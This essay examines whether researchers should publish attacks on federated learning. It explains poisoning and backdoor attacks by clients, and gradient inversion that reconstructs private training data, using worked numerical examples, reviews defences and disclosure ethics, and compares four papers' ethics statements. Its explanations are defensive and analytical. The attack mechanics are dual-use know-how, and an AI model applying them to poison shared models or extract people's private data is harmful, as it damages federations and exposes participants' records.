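# The Ethics of Publishing Attacks on Federated Learning

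## How federated learning works and how it can be attacked

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay where they are. Phones, hospitals or banks each train a copy of the model on their own records and send only the changes to a coordinating party, which combines them into a shared model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), a group at Google, named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* and proposed it for phones, whose photos and typed messages are useful for training but often too private to collect. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019), a survey from 25 institutions, lists Google's Gboard keyboard and Apple's "Hey Siri" among the early uses, and medical imaging and reinsurance among the applications that others had proposed or described.

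Researchers also publish ways to break federated learning. Some papers show how a participant can corrupt the shared model, and others show how to reconstruct the private data used to train it. The usual justification is that publication prompts new defences, gives defenders attacks to test against, and warns people who rely on the method. But publication also shows potential attackers how to carry out the attack. How much weight each consideration deserves depends partly on what information passes between the participants, who can see it, and who can change it.

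### One round of training

The coordinating party is the server, and each device or institution that holds data is a client. A model is, for present purposes, a long list of numbers (its parameters). At the start of a round the server picks some clients and sends them the current model. Each client trains it on local data, adjusting the parameters so that the model makes smaller errors, and returns the result. The server averages what comes back, and the average is the starting point for the next round. McMahan and colleagues weight the average by the amount of data each client holds:

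w′ = Σₖ (nₖ / n) · wₖ

Here wₖ is the list of parameters that client k returns, nₖ is the number of training examples it holds, n is the total number held by the clients in the round, and w′ is the new shared model. A client with 300 of 1,000 examples has a weight of 0.3.

A client may return the change in the parameters, called its update, instead of the parameters themselves. The server can calculate one from the other because it has the client's starting parameters. In the simplest variant, the client computes one step and its update is a gradient, which contains one number per parameter, the rate at which the model's error would grow if that parameter grew.

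Federated learning is meant to protect privacy by keeping the raw data on the client. McMahan and colleagues pointed out that an update cannot contain more information than the data it came from, and will generally contain much less. But they also acknowledged from the start, in a footnote to the same paper, that for a simple text model the non-zero entries of a gradient "reveal exactly which words the user has entered on the device".

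Federations differ enormously in size. Avent and colleagues put the typical population for phones at between a million and ten billion devices, with the server picking 50 to 5,000 for each round. Training takes 500 to 10,000 rounds over one to ten days, and each phone will probably take part only once. A federation of hospitals or banks has between two and a hundred members. The server can address each by name, and most of them take part in every round. *The Federation Strikes Back* (Zhao, Bagchi and colleagues, 2024) adds that such institutions tend to trust one another more. An attacker with a single compromised phone may get only one chance to interfere, while a dishonest bank can adjust its attack and try again every round, although the server knows its identity.

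Security researchers describe an attacker with a threat model, which states who the attacker is, what they know, what they can do and what they want. A client sees the model each time it takes part and can send back any update. The server can read every update unless cryptography prevents it, and it decides what model to send out. An outsider sees only the finished model, or perhaps only its outputs. Threat models also distinguish an honest-but-curious server, which follows the protocol but tries to learn private data from what it receives, from a malicious server, which may tamper with the model before sending it. The same distinction applies to clients.

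### Poisoning attacks

In a poisoning attack, a client trains on false data or sends false updates to damage the shared model or change its behaviour. The server cannot easily detect this because it never receives the data and cannot check that an update came from honest training.

For example, suppose a model has one parameter and is trained by ten clients with equal amounts of data, so the server takes a simple average of their updates. If nine honest clients send +1 and the tenth sends −20, the average is (9 × 1 − 20) / 10 = −1.1, so the parameter decreases even though nine of the ten updates would have increased it.

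Now suppose the server caps the size of each update at 2 before averaging. The honest updates pass through unchanged, the false one becomes −2, and the average is (9 − 2) / 10 = +0.7. The attacker has slowed the training (with ten honest clients, the average would have been +1) but no longer decides its direction. The cap only helps while attackers are few. With four malicious clients at −2 and six honest ones at +1, the average is (6 − 8) / 10 = −0.2, and the model moves the wrong way again.

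Real updates have millions of entries, which leaves room for subtler aims than pushing one number down. A backdoor attack is poisoning that makes the model misbehave only on inputs the attacker has chosen. A fraud detector with a backdoor might work perfectly well except on payments that carry one particular reference. Testing its overall accuracy would not bring this to light, because the model really is accurate nearly everywhere. Avent and colleagues describe an experiment in which an attacker who controlled 10% of the participating devices could plant a backdoor even though the server screened for anomalous updates. (Whether anyone could assemble a tenth of a real federation is a separate matter.)

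An attacker can corrupt a client's training data and let the training run normally, or write a false update directly. Avent and colleagues conjecture that writing the update directly is the stronger method, since false data can affect the model only through an update. However, more people may be able to corrupt data, which requires influence over what a client collects but no control over its software. Whoever runs the server could spoil the model far more easily, but most of the poisoning literature treats the client as the attacker.

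### Gradient inversion

Gradient inversion targets a client's training data rather than the model, reconstructing the data from the update the client sent. The usual attacker is an honest-but-curious server.

In one case the reconstruction is plain division. A fully connected layer is a basic building block of neural networks. Each unit in it multiplies every input by a weight, adds up the products, and adds a constant, the bias. For a unit with three inputs:

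z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + b

Let d be the rate at which the model's error changes as z changes. Raising the bias by a small amount raises z by the same amount, so the gradient for the bias is d. Raising the weight w₁ by a small amount raises z by x₁ times that amount, so the gradient for w₁ is d · x₁, and the other weights follow the same pattern. Dividing each weight gradient by the bias gradient cancels d and leaves the input. If a client trains on one example and sends a bias gradient of 0.5 and weight gradients of (1.0, −0.5, 0.25), the client's data were (2, −1, 0.5).

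The only condition is that d is not zero. Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues proved in *Inverting Gradients* (2020) that this method can recover the input to a fully connected layer whatever the rest of the network looks like. If other kinds of layer come first, the division gives the output of those layers, which may be quite different from the original photograph.

Averaging the gradients of several examples blurs what the server recovers. Suppose the client trains on a second example, (0, 3, 1), which also has a d of 0.5, and sends the average of the two gradients. The bias gradient is still 0.5, and the weight gradients are now (0.5, 0.5, 0.375). Dividing the weight gradients by the bias gradient gives (1, 1, 0.75), the midpoint of the two examples. In general, the server gets an average of all the inputs, weighted by the d of each example. *Robbing the Fed* (2021) describes the result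 for a large batch of similar pictures as a "mashup" that leaks little private information.

Averaging gradients over a batch does not always hide individual examples. Many networks use units that switch off for some inputs, and a unit that is off contributes nothing to the gradient. If a unit is on for only one example in the batch, its gradient comes from that example alone, and the server can recover the example exactly by division. Boenisch, Dziedzic and colleagues (2021), in *When the Curious Abandon Honesty*, found that this happens in ordinary training with an honest-but-curious server, though less often as batches grow. They also found that a malicious server could make it common by altering the model's weights beforehand, and could recover more than half the images perfectly from batches of 100.

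Where no formula applies, the attacker has to search, trying out artificial data until its gradient resembles the one the client sent. Geiping and colleagues did this with gradients averaged over as many as 100 images, and several of the images were still recognisable. *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) derives a bound on the error of such searches under simplifying assumptions. The bound grows with the square root of the number of examples and of the image resolution, and in the paper's experiments several steps of local training made reconstruction harder still. Mixing therefore makes reconstruction harder while new attacks make it easier, and *SPEAR++* (2025), which itself improves the attack, says it is poorly understood when gradient inversion is a realistic threat.

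*Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning* (Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack by an honest-but-curious client, which never sees anyone else's update but does see the model before and after a round. The client calculates the average gradient from the difference, then removes its own share to get the average of everyone else's. The method identifies sentences whose gradients fit that average, subtracts their contribution, and searches the remainder, where fainter sentences are easier to detect. It recovered up to 80.2% of the other clients' sentences exactly, from averages on which earlier methods failed completely. The full method works on only one family of language models, and recovery falls towards zero when the average contains enough text. It also makes mistakes on longer passages, and at 64 tokens (words or pieces of words)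 about one in five of the sentences it accepted was wrong. Averaging over many clients had looked like decent protection against other participants, but this result makes it hard to rely on.

An outsider has no access to the updates and must work from the finished model. NIST's *Privacy Attacks in Federated Learning*, a post that the US standards institute produced with a British government centre, treats this as a separate class of attack. Large models sometimes memorise parts of their training data, and researchers have extracted memorised passages from language models trained without federated learning. According to the post, protecting the updates ("input privacy") does not protect the trained model ("output privacy"), or vice versa.

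### Three defences

Robust aggregation replaces the plain average with a rule that limits the influence of any malicious client. The cap in the example above is such a rule. Others take the median value for each parameter, or keep only the update closest to its neighbours. The server applies the rule, so it has to be honest. *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020) reports that the simple cap cut the success rate of a backdoor in an image-recognition task from 90% to 26% without affecting the model's ordinary performance. However, a rule that discards outliers may also discard updates from honest clients with unusual data, such as a hospital with rare patients. Each rule also assumes something about what an attack looks like. Rules that compare distances, for instance, assume that honest updates cluster together. *Stealth by Conformity*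 (2025) showed that an attacker can steer poisoned updates into the range a rule accepts and still do damage. This is an adaptive attack, meaning one designed with knowledge of the particular defence it faces. Robust aggregation doesn't protect against gradient inversion, because the server still reads every update.

Secure aggregation uses cryptography to let the server see only the sum of the clients' updates, which protects against a server that tries to inspect individual ones. In one common approach, clients add secret numbers that cancel out. If two clients hold 3 and 5 and share the secret 40, one sends 43 and the other sends −35. Neither number reveals the client's update to the server, but they add up to 8. The protection requires extra computation and communication, and the protocol has to cope with phones that drop out halfway. Secure aggregation does not prevent poisoning and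 makes it harder to stop, because most rules for robust aggregation need to examine updates one at a time. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019) suggests a partial solution in which a client proves cryptographically that its update is below the cap without revealing it, if the proof were efficient enough. Secure aggregation also does not hide what the sum itself reveals. The client attack by Shrikanth and colleagues starts from the average, so it needs nothing that secure aggregation conceals. Boenisch and colleagues cite work in which a malicious server sends different models to different clients to isolate one client's update within the total.

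Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change what is released. Take two datasets D and D′ that differ only in one person's contribution, a randomized training procedure A, and any set S of possible results. The procedure satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if P[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ. When δ is negligible, one person's presence raises the probability of any result by at most about a tenth if ε is 0.1, but can multiply it by about 20 if ε is 3. To achieve this, engineers usually cap each contribution and then add random noise. Who adds the noise determines which attackers it stops. If the server adds it, the guarantee protects against outsiders and other clients, but the server still sees everything. If each client adds it, the guarantee also protects against the server, but the model loses more accuracy. In *Local and Central Differential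 Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning*, noise from each client at ε = 2.5 reduced accuracy on the image task to 67%. In the client attack above, capping alone still allowed 100 of 128 sentences to be recovered, while every level of added noise that Shrikanth and colleagues tried reduced that to zero. Because differential privacy limits each contribution, it also dampens poisoning, but *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) found that settings strict enough to defeat its backdoor greatly reduced the model's accuracy on its main task. The guarantee weakens as more malicious clients work together. It also does not hide patterns that hold across the whole dataset, which the model is meant to learn. A federation of hospitals must also choose between limiting the effect of one patient's record and limiting the effect of a hospital's whole contribution, which is a stronger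 guarantee.

A designer can combine these defences, but their drawbacks add up. A hospital consortium that worries about a dishonest member needs to inspect updates, but it also needs to hide them if it worries about the company running the server. Published attacks would help such a consortium decide which threat to take more seriously.

### What the author of an attack has to decide

A dishonest member can read the same papers. Knowledge or tools are dual-use when they can serve both protection and harm, and both worked examples are dual-use. From the division that returned (2, −1, 0.5), an engineer can learn not to let clients send the gradient of a single example, and a curious server operator can learn to apply the same division to any such gradient that arrives. Someone who reads that a cap of 2 blunts an update of −20 has a reason either to install the cap or to send −2, which the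 cap allows.

A researcher with a new attack must first decide whether to publish it and, if so, what to include. A paper can state that a weakness exists, explain the mathematics, report how well the attack works under various conditions, or supply software that carries it out. Each addition helps both testers and attackers, though perhaps not equally. Geiping and colleagues released their code publicly. Shrikanth and colleagues describe their method in detail and say they introduce it "for awareness purposes". The researcher must also decide whom to tell before the public, which is fairly simple for a bug in one company's product but much harder for a weakness in averaging itself. Finally, the researcher must decide whether to publish at once, after a fixed delay, or only when a defence is ready.

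## The case for publishing attacks

Published attacks on federated learning exploit weaknesses that the researchers did not create. Gradients reveal training data because of how networks learn, and one client can skew an average because every value affects it. If researchers keep quiet, the weaknesses remain, and the people who could repair, test for or avoid them may never hear of them.

Authors tend to treat the three usual benefits of publishing attacks (better defences, better tests and wider awareness) as one, but each depends on different premises and justifies publishing different things.

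### Three arguments

Chen, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Denial-of-Service*, write that they reveal weaknesses "strictly to improve defense". Spelled out, the argument from defence research is:

- Factual: The weakness is real, and the people able to fix it do not know about it or do not take it seriously.
- Factual: Publishing the attack will lead someone to develop a defence, and federations to adopt it, sooner than they otherwise would.
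- Factual: That defence will prevent more harm than attackers do with the help of the paper, including the harm they do before the defence arrives.
- Moral: Researchers may expose some people to extra risk if this reduces harm overall.
- Conclusion: Researchers may publish the attack.

Authors rarely state the moral premise that better protection later can justify extra risk now. It is open to dispute, because the patients whose records leak this year may not be those a better defence protects in three years. An author who publishes a defence with the attack relies on this premise much less, because the period of extra risk is shorter.

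The argument from testing starts from the fact that a defence can look strong merely because its designers tried only weak attacks on it. Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Hammer and Anvil*, tailored backdoor attacks to 13 defences. On a standard image dataset they broke all of them with at most four malicious clients out of 20, and some with only one. (Tramèr and colleagues had earlier used adaptive attacks to break 13 defences in another area of machine learning.) The argument runs:

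- Factual: Existing tests miss some of the ways in which defences fail.
- Factual: This attack exposes at least one of them.
- Factual: The people who need to run the test cannot get the attack privately or easily build it themselves.
- Moral: Anyone who asks others to rely on a defence should first test it against the best attacks available.
- Conclusion: Researchers should publish the attack in a form that others can run.

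This argument holds even if no new defence follows, because a test can show a federation which of its existing options work. Shrikanth and colleagues, for example, provided two pieces of information that an engineer can use today. They found that their client attack recovered nothing when the server used FedAdam, a method that rescales the change to each parameter, but warned that an attack designed with FedAdam in mind might still succeed.

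The third argument is about awareness. Shrikanth and colleagues want readers to stop treating aggregation alone as a privacy guarantee. El Mestari, Zuziak and Lenzini (2025), in *Poison to Detect*, study a dishonest server and complain that the problem is "still not visible enough". Their reasoning needs fewer premises:

- Factual: People who run or join federations believe that the method protects them more than it does.
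- Factual: Publication will reach them, directly or through others, and correct the belief.
- Moral: People are entitled to know about risks to their data, even when they can do little about them.
- Conclusion: Someone who discovers such a risk should make it public.

This argument rests largely on the moral premise, which would hold even if no defence ever followed. But the premise only supports telling people that the risk exists and how serious it is. A patient deciding whether to let a hospital use her notes needs to know that another member of the federation might be able to read them, but not how the attack's search procedure works.

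### Four ethics statements

Many papers now include an ethics statement, in which authors discuss the harms and benefits of their work. The statements in the four papers above differ a good deal.

| Paper | Benefit named | Misuse | Defence | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shrikanth and colleagues (November 2026) | Privacy assessments, stronger defences; awareness elsewhere in the paper | Admits a "dual-use risk" | Tests existing ones, offers none | Public |
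| Chen and colleagues (January 2026) | Better defences | Not mentioned | None | Public, although the statement promises a future release |
| Fenaux and colleagues (2025) | Further research on defences | Implied: a new defence is to limit the attack's impact | New combined defence | Public |
| El Mestari and colleagues (2025) | Safety of participants, awareness | Concludes that the material cannot serve malicious ends | Three detection methods | Public |

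Shrikanth and colleagues are the most direct about misuse, writing that their attack "could enable unauthorized access to sensitive information", but they do not explain why the benefits outweigh the risk. They note that they used existing research datasets and took nothing from live federations. However, their paper prints sentences that the attack recovered from the Enron emails, including people's names, telephone numbers and a remark about a medical appointment. Those emails have been public since the investigation of Enron's collapse, so the examples expose little that was hidden. They show what is at stake better than a percentage does, but they would have done so equally well with the names and numbers blacked out.

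The statement by Chen and colleagues is three sentences long and does not mention misuse, although the rest of the paper explains who would want the attack. The attack targets a variant of federated learning in which clients send rankings of a network's connections instead of numerical updates. A company that competes in online advertising auctions could use it to keep a rival's model slightly worse than its own without arousing suspicion. In the main experiments, the attack held accuracy within about 0.2 percentage points of the chosen level on average, whichever of nine aggregation rules the server used. Chen and colleagues offer no defence, so their ethical case depends on somebody else producing one. They say they will release the code "with appropriate safeguards" but do not describe the safeguards, and the abstract already links to the code.

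Fenaux and colleagues have a stronger case because they also offer a defence. It combines a filter on incoming updates with a further round of training on clean data held by the server. Three versions withstood every attack in the paper, even with eight malicious clients out of 20. The ethics statement says that the defence "prevents" the new attack, which slightly overstates the result. The paper counts a defence as successful if the backdoor works on fewer than half of the attacker's chosen inputs, and in the main image test it still worked on between 14% and 36% of them. Three other combinations failed against two to four malicious clients. The server also needs a clean sample, about 4% of the size of the training data in these experiments, which some federations may not have. A federation that relies on a defence the attacks broke is worse off because of the paper until it switches to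 one of the successful versions.

*Poison to Detect* has by far the longest statement. El Mestari and colleagues listed everyone publication might harm, considered the possible effects on them, looked for ways to reduce those effects, and then decided to publish. They conclude that the benefits outweigh the harms "(if any)". One of their reasons is that nobody can use the code maliciously, because they ran the attack only in simulation. But running it only in simulation does not limit what others can do with the code.

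Of the four papers, theirs gives defenders the most compared with what it gives attackers. This was a better argument for publishing, but their statement hardly uses it. In the attack they study, the server secretly leaves most clients out of the average that it sends to its target, so that the target's model memorises the target's own data. The paper measures this with a test of whether a given record was in the training data, scored so that 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On a set of medical images, the attack raised the score from 0.75 to 0.97. A dishonest server operator could think of leaving clients out without reading the paper, and the paper gives clients three ways to detect it. When the server targeted one client, each method could detect the attack within two rounds. The most reliable one gave no false alarms on four of the five datasets, though it mostly failed when the server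 targeted several clients at once.

All four teams released code. Chen and colleagues endorse "responsible disclosure", but none of the statements mentions telling a developer or federation before publication, or discusses publishing the paper without the code. Four papers cannot represent the whole literature, but they show that researchers can reach the same decision with quite different assessments of the risk, or without stating one.

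### Why secrecy may not help

The idea that security should not depend on a secret design is much older than machine learning. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, a linguist who wrote about military ciphers, argued that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy learns everything about it except the key. A design that thousands of people use will leak sooner or later, and replacing it is much harder than changing a key, which takes minutes.

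Fenaux and colleagues cite cryptography as the model for their tests. They assume an attacker who knows the server's aggregation rule, its exact settings and the updates that honest clients are about to send. Real attackers will usually know less, so a defence that survives this one should survive them too, and it will not fail if someone publishes its settings.

Kerckhoffs's principle supports publishing attacks only indirectly, because it is advice to designers, who can follow it while keeping an attack confidential until the repair is ready. The principle also assumes a key. Secure aggregation has keys, but a rule such as a cap on the size of updates does not, so it has to protect the model even when attackers know it. Publishing an attack on such a rule may reveal that it never offered much protection, but a federation that was relying on it still has to find another defense.

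In the 1990s, many computer security researchers grew tired of reporting flaws to software companies that then did nothing, and began posting the details on public mailing lists such as Bugtraq. Supporters of this full-disclosure movement argued that publicity would force companies to act. They also argued that users needed the details, because systems are configured differently and a bare announcement does not tell an administrator whether hers is in danger.

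The point about configuration applies well to federated learning. In one set of tests by Shrikanth and colleagues, with four clients contributing eight passages each, the attack recovered every passage when the limit was 48 tokens but far fewer when it was 96. In another, with 512 short sentences in the average, it recovered a little over 40%. A hospital consortium could compare these figures with its own settings, which it could not do with a warning that "federated learning may leak text." The point about pressure applies less well, because no company owns the average in the way that a company owns a product it can patch.

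Supporters of full disclosure add that attackers may find the flaw anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe use the term counterfactual possession for the question of whether attackers or defenders would have had the knowledge without publication. This field shows some sign of parallel discovery. Shrikanth and colleagues cite SOMP, a method from March 2026, eight months before their own paper, that also tries to recover text from combined gradients. But both groups built on earlier published attacks, so their work shows that researchers who read one another's papers arrive at similar ideas. It gives little evidence of whether a criminal without those papers would have done so.

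Data theft is also harder to notice than most other theft. When the law professor Peter Swire presented a paper on disclosure to the Full Disclosure mailing list in 2004, Aitel, a security researcher, objected to its comparison of computer security with physical security. People know whether someone stole their chair today, he wrote, but not whether someone hacked them. Gradient inversion is an extreme case because an honest-but-curious server already holds the update and leaves no trace on the client's device. Clients cannot learn about the danger from past incidents that may never come to light, so they depend on someone demonstrating the attack.

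People may not be able to depend on the operator to tell them about risks. According to Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, Swire's later work separates the security motive for secrecy from the competitive one. A company that has advertised federated learning as private has a commercial reason to keep quiet about a flaw, even when silence does not help its users. This strengthens the claim that people are entitled to hear about risks from someone else.

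Scientists also need to publish so that others can check their results. When Shrikanth and colleagues wanted to compare their attack with another, SOMP, they could not find the original code and had to write their own version, which recovered no sentence exactly. The comparison would be more convincing if they had run the original, since readers cannot rule out that the new version left something out. Fenaux and colleagues had a similar problem with a defence called MESAS. Without its code, they could argue that their theory implied MESAS would fail, but they could not test this.

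### Swire's model of disclosure

Computer scientists say there is no security through obscurity, while a wartime poster warned that loose lips sink ships. Swire (2004), in *New paper on Security and Obscurity*, asked how both could be right. His answer, which Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* summarises, depends on how much disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders.

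Openness is the better policy when disclosure helps defenders a lot and attackers little, which Swire calls the open-source paradigm. Secrecy is better when disclosure helps attackers a lot and defenders little, as with the route of a troop ship. Information that helps both is best shared with only some people, and information that helps neither can be public.

Swire then explains why computer security so often favours openness. A hidden trap works best the first time an enemy meets it. If the enemy can easily come back and learn from each attempt, the secret soon stops being useful. Hackers can probe firewalls, mass-market software and encryption methods in this way.

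Much of federated learning has the same feature. A server operator who wants to try gradient inversion can save one update and work on it indefinitely. Shrikanth and colleagues needed only one data-centre processor, and each run on their smallest test settings took 34 to 69 seconds. A dishonest bank can adjust its poisoning every round. The owner of a compromised phone can rehearse at home but may get only one real attempt, which he may waste if he does not know which filter the server uses. Keeping a defence's settings secret is more useful in that case, at least as an extra layer.

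Disclosure also does more good when a system has many independent users, when nobody can warn only the well-intentioned ones, and when no authority can order them all to install a fix. This is true of a general weakness in averaging, since hospitals and companies that a researcher has never heard of may use the same open-source software. Publishing a flaw specific to Google's keyboard does less good, because Google runs the server and distributes the software on the phones.

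Swire doubted some of the assumptions behind openness, particularly that attackers already know whatever a publication tells them. He compared this with the strongest form of the efficient-markets hypothesis, which holds that share prices already reflect all information, public or private. Shostack + Friends Blog replied that information about flaws circulates in public, restricted and underground markets, and that the case for disclosure requires only that attackers already know enough. That is a fair correction, but software flaws have had an underground market for years, and someone who applies the argument to federated learning needs a reason to think that its attackers are similarly well informed.

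To apply the model to a particular attack, someone still has to estimate how much publication would help each side.

### From attacks in general to one paper

Research on attacks can motivate defences, but it doesn't follow that a particular paper will. The paper may be the tenth to exploit a well-known weakness, or it may attack a variant of federated learning that nobody uses. Engineers may already have a remedy and reject it because it reduces accuracy too much, in which case another attack may not change their minds.

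Defenders of publication can reply that nobody knows in advance which papers will matter, so the sensible policy is to publish them all. Suppose each of ten attack papers enables 5 units of harm, and one of them leads to a defence that prevents 100. Publishing all ten enables 50 units of harm and prevents 100, which is better than publishing none. This is a good argument for a general presumption in favour of publishing, provided the real numbers are similar.

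It is a weaker argument for never making exceptions. If the authors could recognise five of the nine fruitless papers beforehand, withholding those would avoid another 25 units of harm without losing any benefit. Authors often know whether they have found a new weakness or only raised the success rate on an old one, whether a tested defence already stops the attack, and whether they can offer a defence themselves.

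There is also a difference between publishing a paper and publishing everything. When Swire's article first circulated, Farber (2004), in *more on A Model for when Disclosure Helps Security*, forwarded a reply from David Byrden, who objected to treating disclosure as all or nothing. Byrden wrote that supporters of openness do not want every detail made public. Disclosure in attack papers is also a matter of degree, and each of the three arguments supports a different amount of detail. Awareness requires a clear statement of the risk and the conditions under which it arises. Defence research usually requires an explanation of why the attack works. Only testing and the need to check results give much support to releasing code.

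Even then, the people who need the code are mostly researchers and engineers, and an author could send it to them on request. To justify a public release, an author also has to argue that requests would not work well enough. That may be true, since a student or a small hospital might never get a reply, and authors change jobs and lose files. But this argument does not appear in any of the four ethics statements.

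The best reason for releasing an attack's original code is that researchers who compare defences need to run the same version of the attack. Otherwise, they cannot tell whether a difference in the results comes from the defence or from the code. This reason is strongest for attacks that many people will use as a benchmark. An attacker, however, can use any version that works. Authors sometimes say that releasing code adds no risk because any competent attacker could write it from the paper. If so, a competent defender could write it too, and the release adds little benefit beyond giving researchers a common version. Where the code is hard to write, releasing it helps both attackers and defenders.

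## The case for restraint

Some knowledge helps attackers more than defenders, and a researcher who finds it may do better to withhold some or all of it. People can support restraint without favouring secrecy in general. They only have to think that the balance between helping attackers and helping defenders varies between fields, and that arguments for openness which work well for software may fail for machine learning.

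### The GPT-2 debate

AI researchers began to argue about this publicly in February 2019, when OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but held back the full version. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explained that people might use the model to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse. OpenAI released a much smaller version and called the decision "an experiment in responsible disclosure". Responsible disclosure is a term from computer security, where researchers often warn a software maker about a flaw before they tell the public. OpenAI accepted that some other groups could reproduce GPT-2, but hoped that a delay would limit how many did so at first and give researchers time to discuss the implications.

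OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in May and August and the full model in November, while selected partners studied possible misuse. According to MIT Technology Review, OpenAI concluded that the staged release and the partnerships were worth repeating. OpenAI also reported minimal evidence of misuse. Hagendorff (2019), in *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning*, doubted that OpenAI could know this, because it mainly monitored online communities and could have missed private plans and later misuse.

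Critics thought the delay in releasing GPT-2 was pointless or harmful. Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version to show that a malicious group could do the same. Another team published Grover, a model designed to write fake news, so that others could study the threat and build detectors.

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, noticed that both sides had borrowed their ideas from computer security. One of the Brown students, for instance, objected to a delay of several months, arguing that software researchers often wait only about a month. Shevlane and Dafoe asked whether conclusions about software flaws hold for AI research, and listed factors that would determine the answer.

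### Shevlane and Dafoe's framework

The framework covers only deliberate misuse and protection against it. It leaves out the other benefits of publishing, such as scientific progress and public scrutiny of laboratories, so a paper that makes misuse somewhat worse may still be worth publishing.

How much a paper helps attackers depends partly on whether they would have had the method anyway, either by discovering it themselves or by getting it from other attackers. Recovering an input by dividing one gradient by another takes one line of algebra, so a curious server operator with a good engineer might well think of it. The search that lets one client recover another client's sentences from an average is much harder to invent.

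The other factor is attackers' capacity to absorb and apply the research. They have to find the paper, understand it, and obtain whatever it leaves out, such as computing power or access to a federation. They may also be able to use defensive knowledge, since a description of a filter helps someone who wants to get past it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise warns that well-intentioned defensive research can make risks worse, and leaves open how to tilt the balance towards safety.

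Defenders' gains depend on the same two factors and three more. If defenders already know about the problem, a warning adds little. If they don't, their gains depend partly on how many more people will work on a solution because of the paper. A good solution also has to be possible. To judge this, Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether the weakness is fundamental to the system or superficial, and whether defenders can detect the attack. Finally, somebody has to spread the solution, which is easier when one party can impose it centrally, as with a change to a website, than when thousands of people must each replace something or change their habits.

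The greater the potential harm, the greater the effect of publishing, whether good or bad. Shevlane and Dafoe also recommend comparing different forms of release, since the results, the method, the code and an easy-to-use tool will each help different people.

### The Goldilocks zone

Publishing an attack makes the most difference to people who can use it but could not have invented it, a range of ability that Shevlane and Dafoe call the Goldilocks zone. It makes little difference to people who would have discovered the attack on their own, or who could not use it even with the paper.

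Suppose three dishonest organisations each run a server and want to reconstruct their clients' data. With invented figures, their chances of success might be:

| Operator | No publication | Paper only | Paper and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large technology company | 90% | 95% | 95% |
| Analytics firm with a few engineers | 10% | 60% | 85% |
| Clinic with no programmers | 0% | 2% | 30% |

The paper raises the analytics firm's chances by 50 percentage points and the others' by at most 5. Releasing the code as well doesn't help the technology company, but it brings the clinic into the zone. A highly original insight would extend the zone toward more capable attackers, because even the technology company might not have thought of it. AI agents that can write working code from a paper would have much the same effect as releasing the code.

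The risk of publishing an attack depends on the whole range of possible attackers. A hostile state or a giant company might have found the attack anyway, but many less capable attackers who could use it once published might not have. Some defenders are in the same position. A hospital consortium with a few engineers may be able to run a published attack against its own system but not to invent one.

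### Why software flaws are unusual

Shevlane and Dafoe think that disclosing software flaws often does favour defenders, at least once the maker has had time to respond. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks. The patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to most users. Attackers are also fairly likely to find such flaws themselves, since there is a constant supply of them and finding one is usually easier than making a scientific discovery.

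Other fields lack these advantages. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. He knew of no simple and fully effective remedy except giving up master keys, which are useful, and someone would have had to change the locks in each building. Publication favors attackers even more with nuclear weapons, because the design of a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone build better shelters.

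Shevlane and Dafoe argue that AI misuse is often hard to repair because it exploits the way people deal with one another. In one example, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. The attack worked because people recognise one another by voice, which nobody can patch. Detection is only a partial remedy, since when the Grover team filtered out the fake articles that its detector caught, the remaining ones were harder to detect. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will make misuse worse overall in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security.

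That conclusion does not automatically carry over to federated learning, because their main examples exploit social habits, whereas poisoning and gradient inversion exploit the way computers combine numbers, which engineers can change. The conclusion about software doesn't automatically carry over either, because gradients reveal training data for the same reason they are useful for training: they depend on the data. In this respect gradient inversion is more like the master key than an ordinary bug.

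Shevlane and Dafoe do not discuss federated learning. Applying their factors to it gives quite different results for poisoning by clients and reconstruction by the server.

### Application to poisoning by clients

Publication matters more for subtle attacks, such as those that stay within the limits of a particular aggregation rule, than for crude ones. It helps the attackers who can follow such a method but could not have devised it. A dishonest client can think of sending an enormous false update without reading a paper, and a server that caps the size of updates will limit its effect.

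Defenders are in a strong position because the server's operator can change the aggregation rule once and protect the next round of training, even across a hundred million phones, without their owners doing anything. The operator also has a motive to act because it wants an accurate model. *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (Corsi, Kilian and Mallah, 2024) argues that attackers often have an advantage because exploiting a weakness takes less coordination than defending against every attack. A central server removes much of that advantage within any one federation.

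The case for publishing a poisoning attack depends partly on whether a good defence exists. The attacks by Fenaux and colleagues broke every existing defence they were tailored to, and some servers lack the clean data that the new defence needs. A new aggregation rule also protects only future rounds and may leave an existing backdoor in place, so the operator might have to retrain the model. The case for publishing is good when a tested rule stops the attack with tolerable drawbacks. It is much weaker when every known rule fails, although operators then have the most reason to know that they are exposed.

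### Application to reconstruction by the server

When a server carries out a reconstruction attack, its operator may also be the party that must install the fix. The operator chooses who takes part, sends out the model, and often supplies the software that clients run. Publishing such an attack gives a dishonest operator a new way to read its clients' data, and protecting them may then depend on that operator giving up the ability.

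In *Reconstructing Individual Data Points in Federated Learning Hardened with Differential Privacy*, Boenisch, Dziedzic and colleagues (2023) showed how much a client's privacy depends on the server's operator. They attacked a system in which secure aggregation hid individual updates and each client added enough noise to protect the total, but not enough to protect its own update. Their malicious server puts one real client into a round full of fake ones, then subtracts the fake clients' known contributions to obtain the real client's update.

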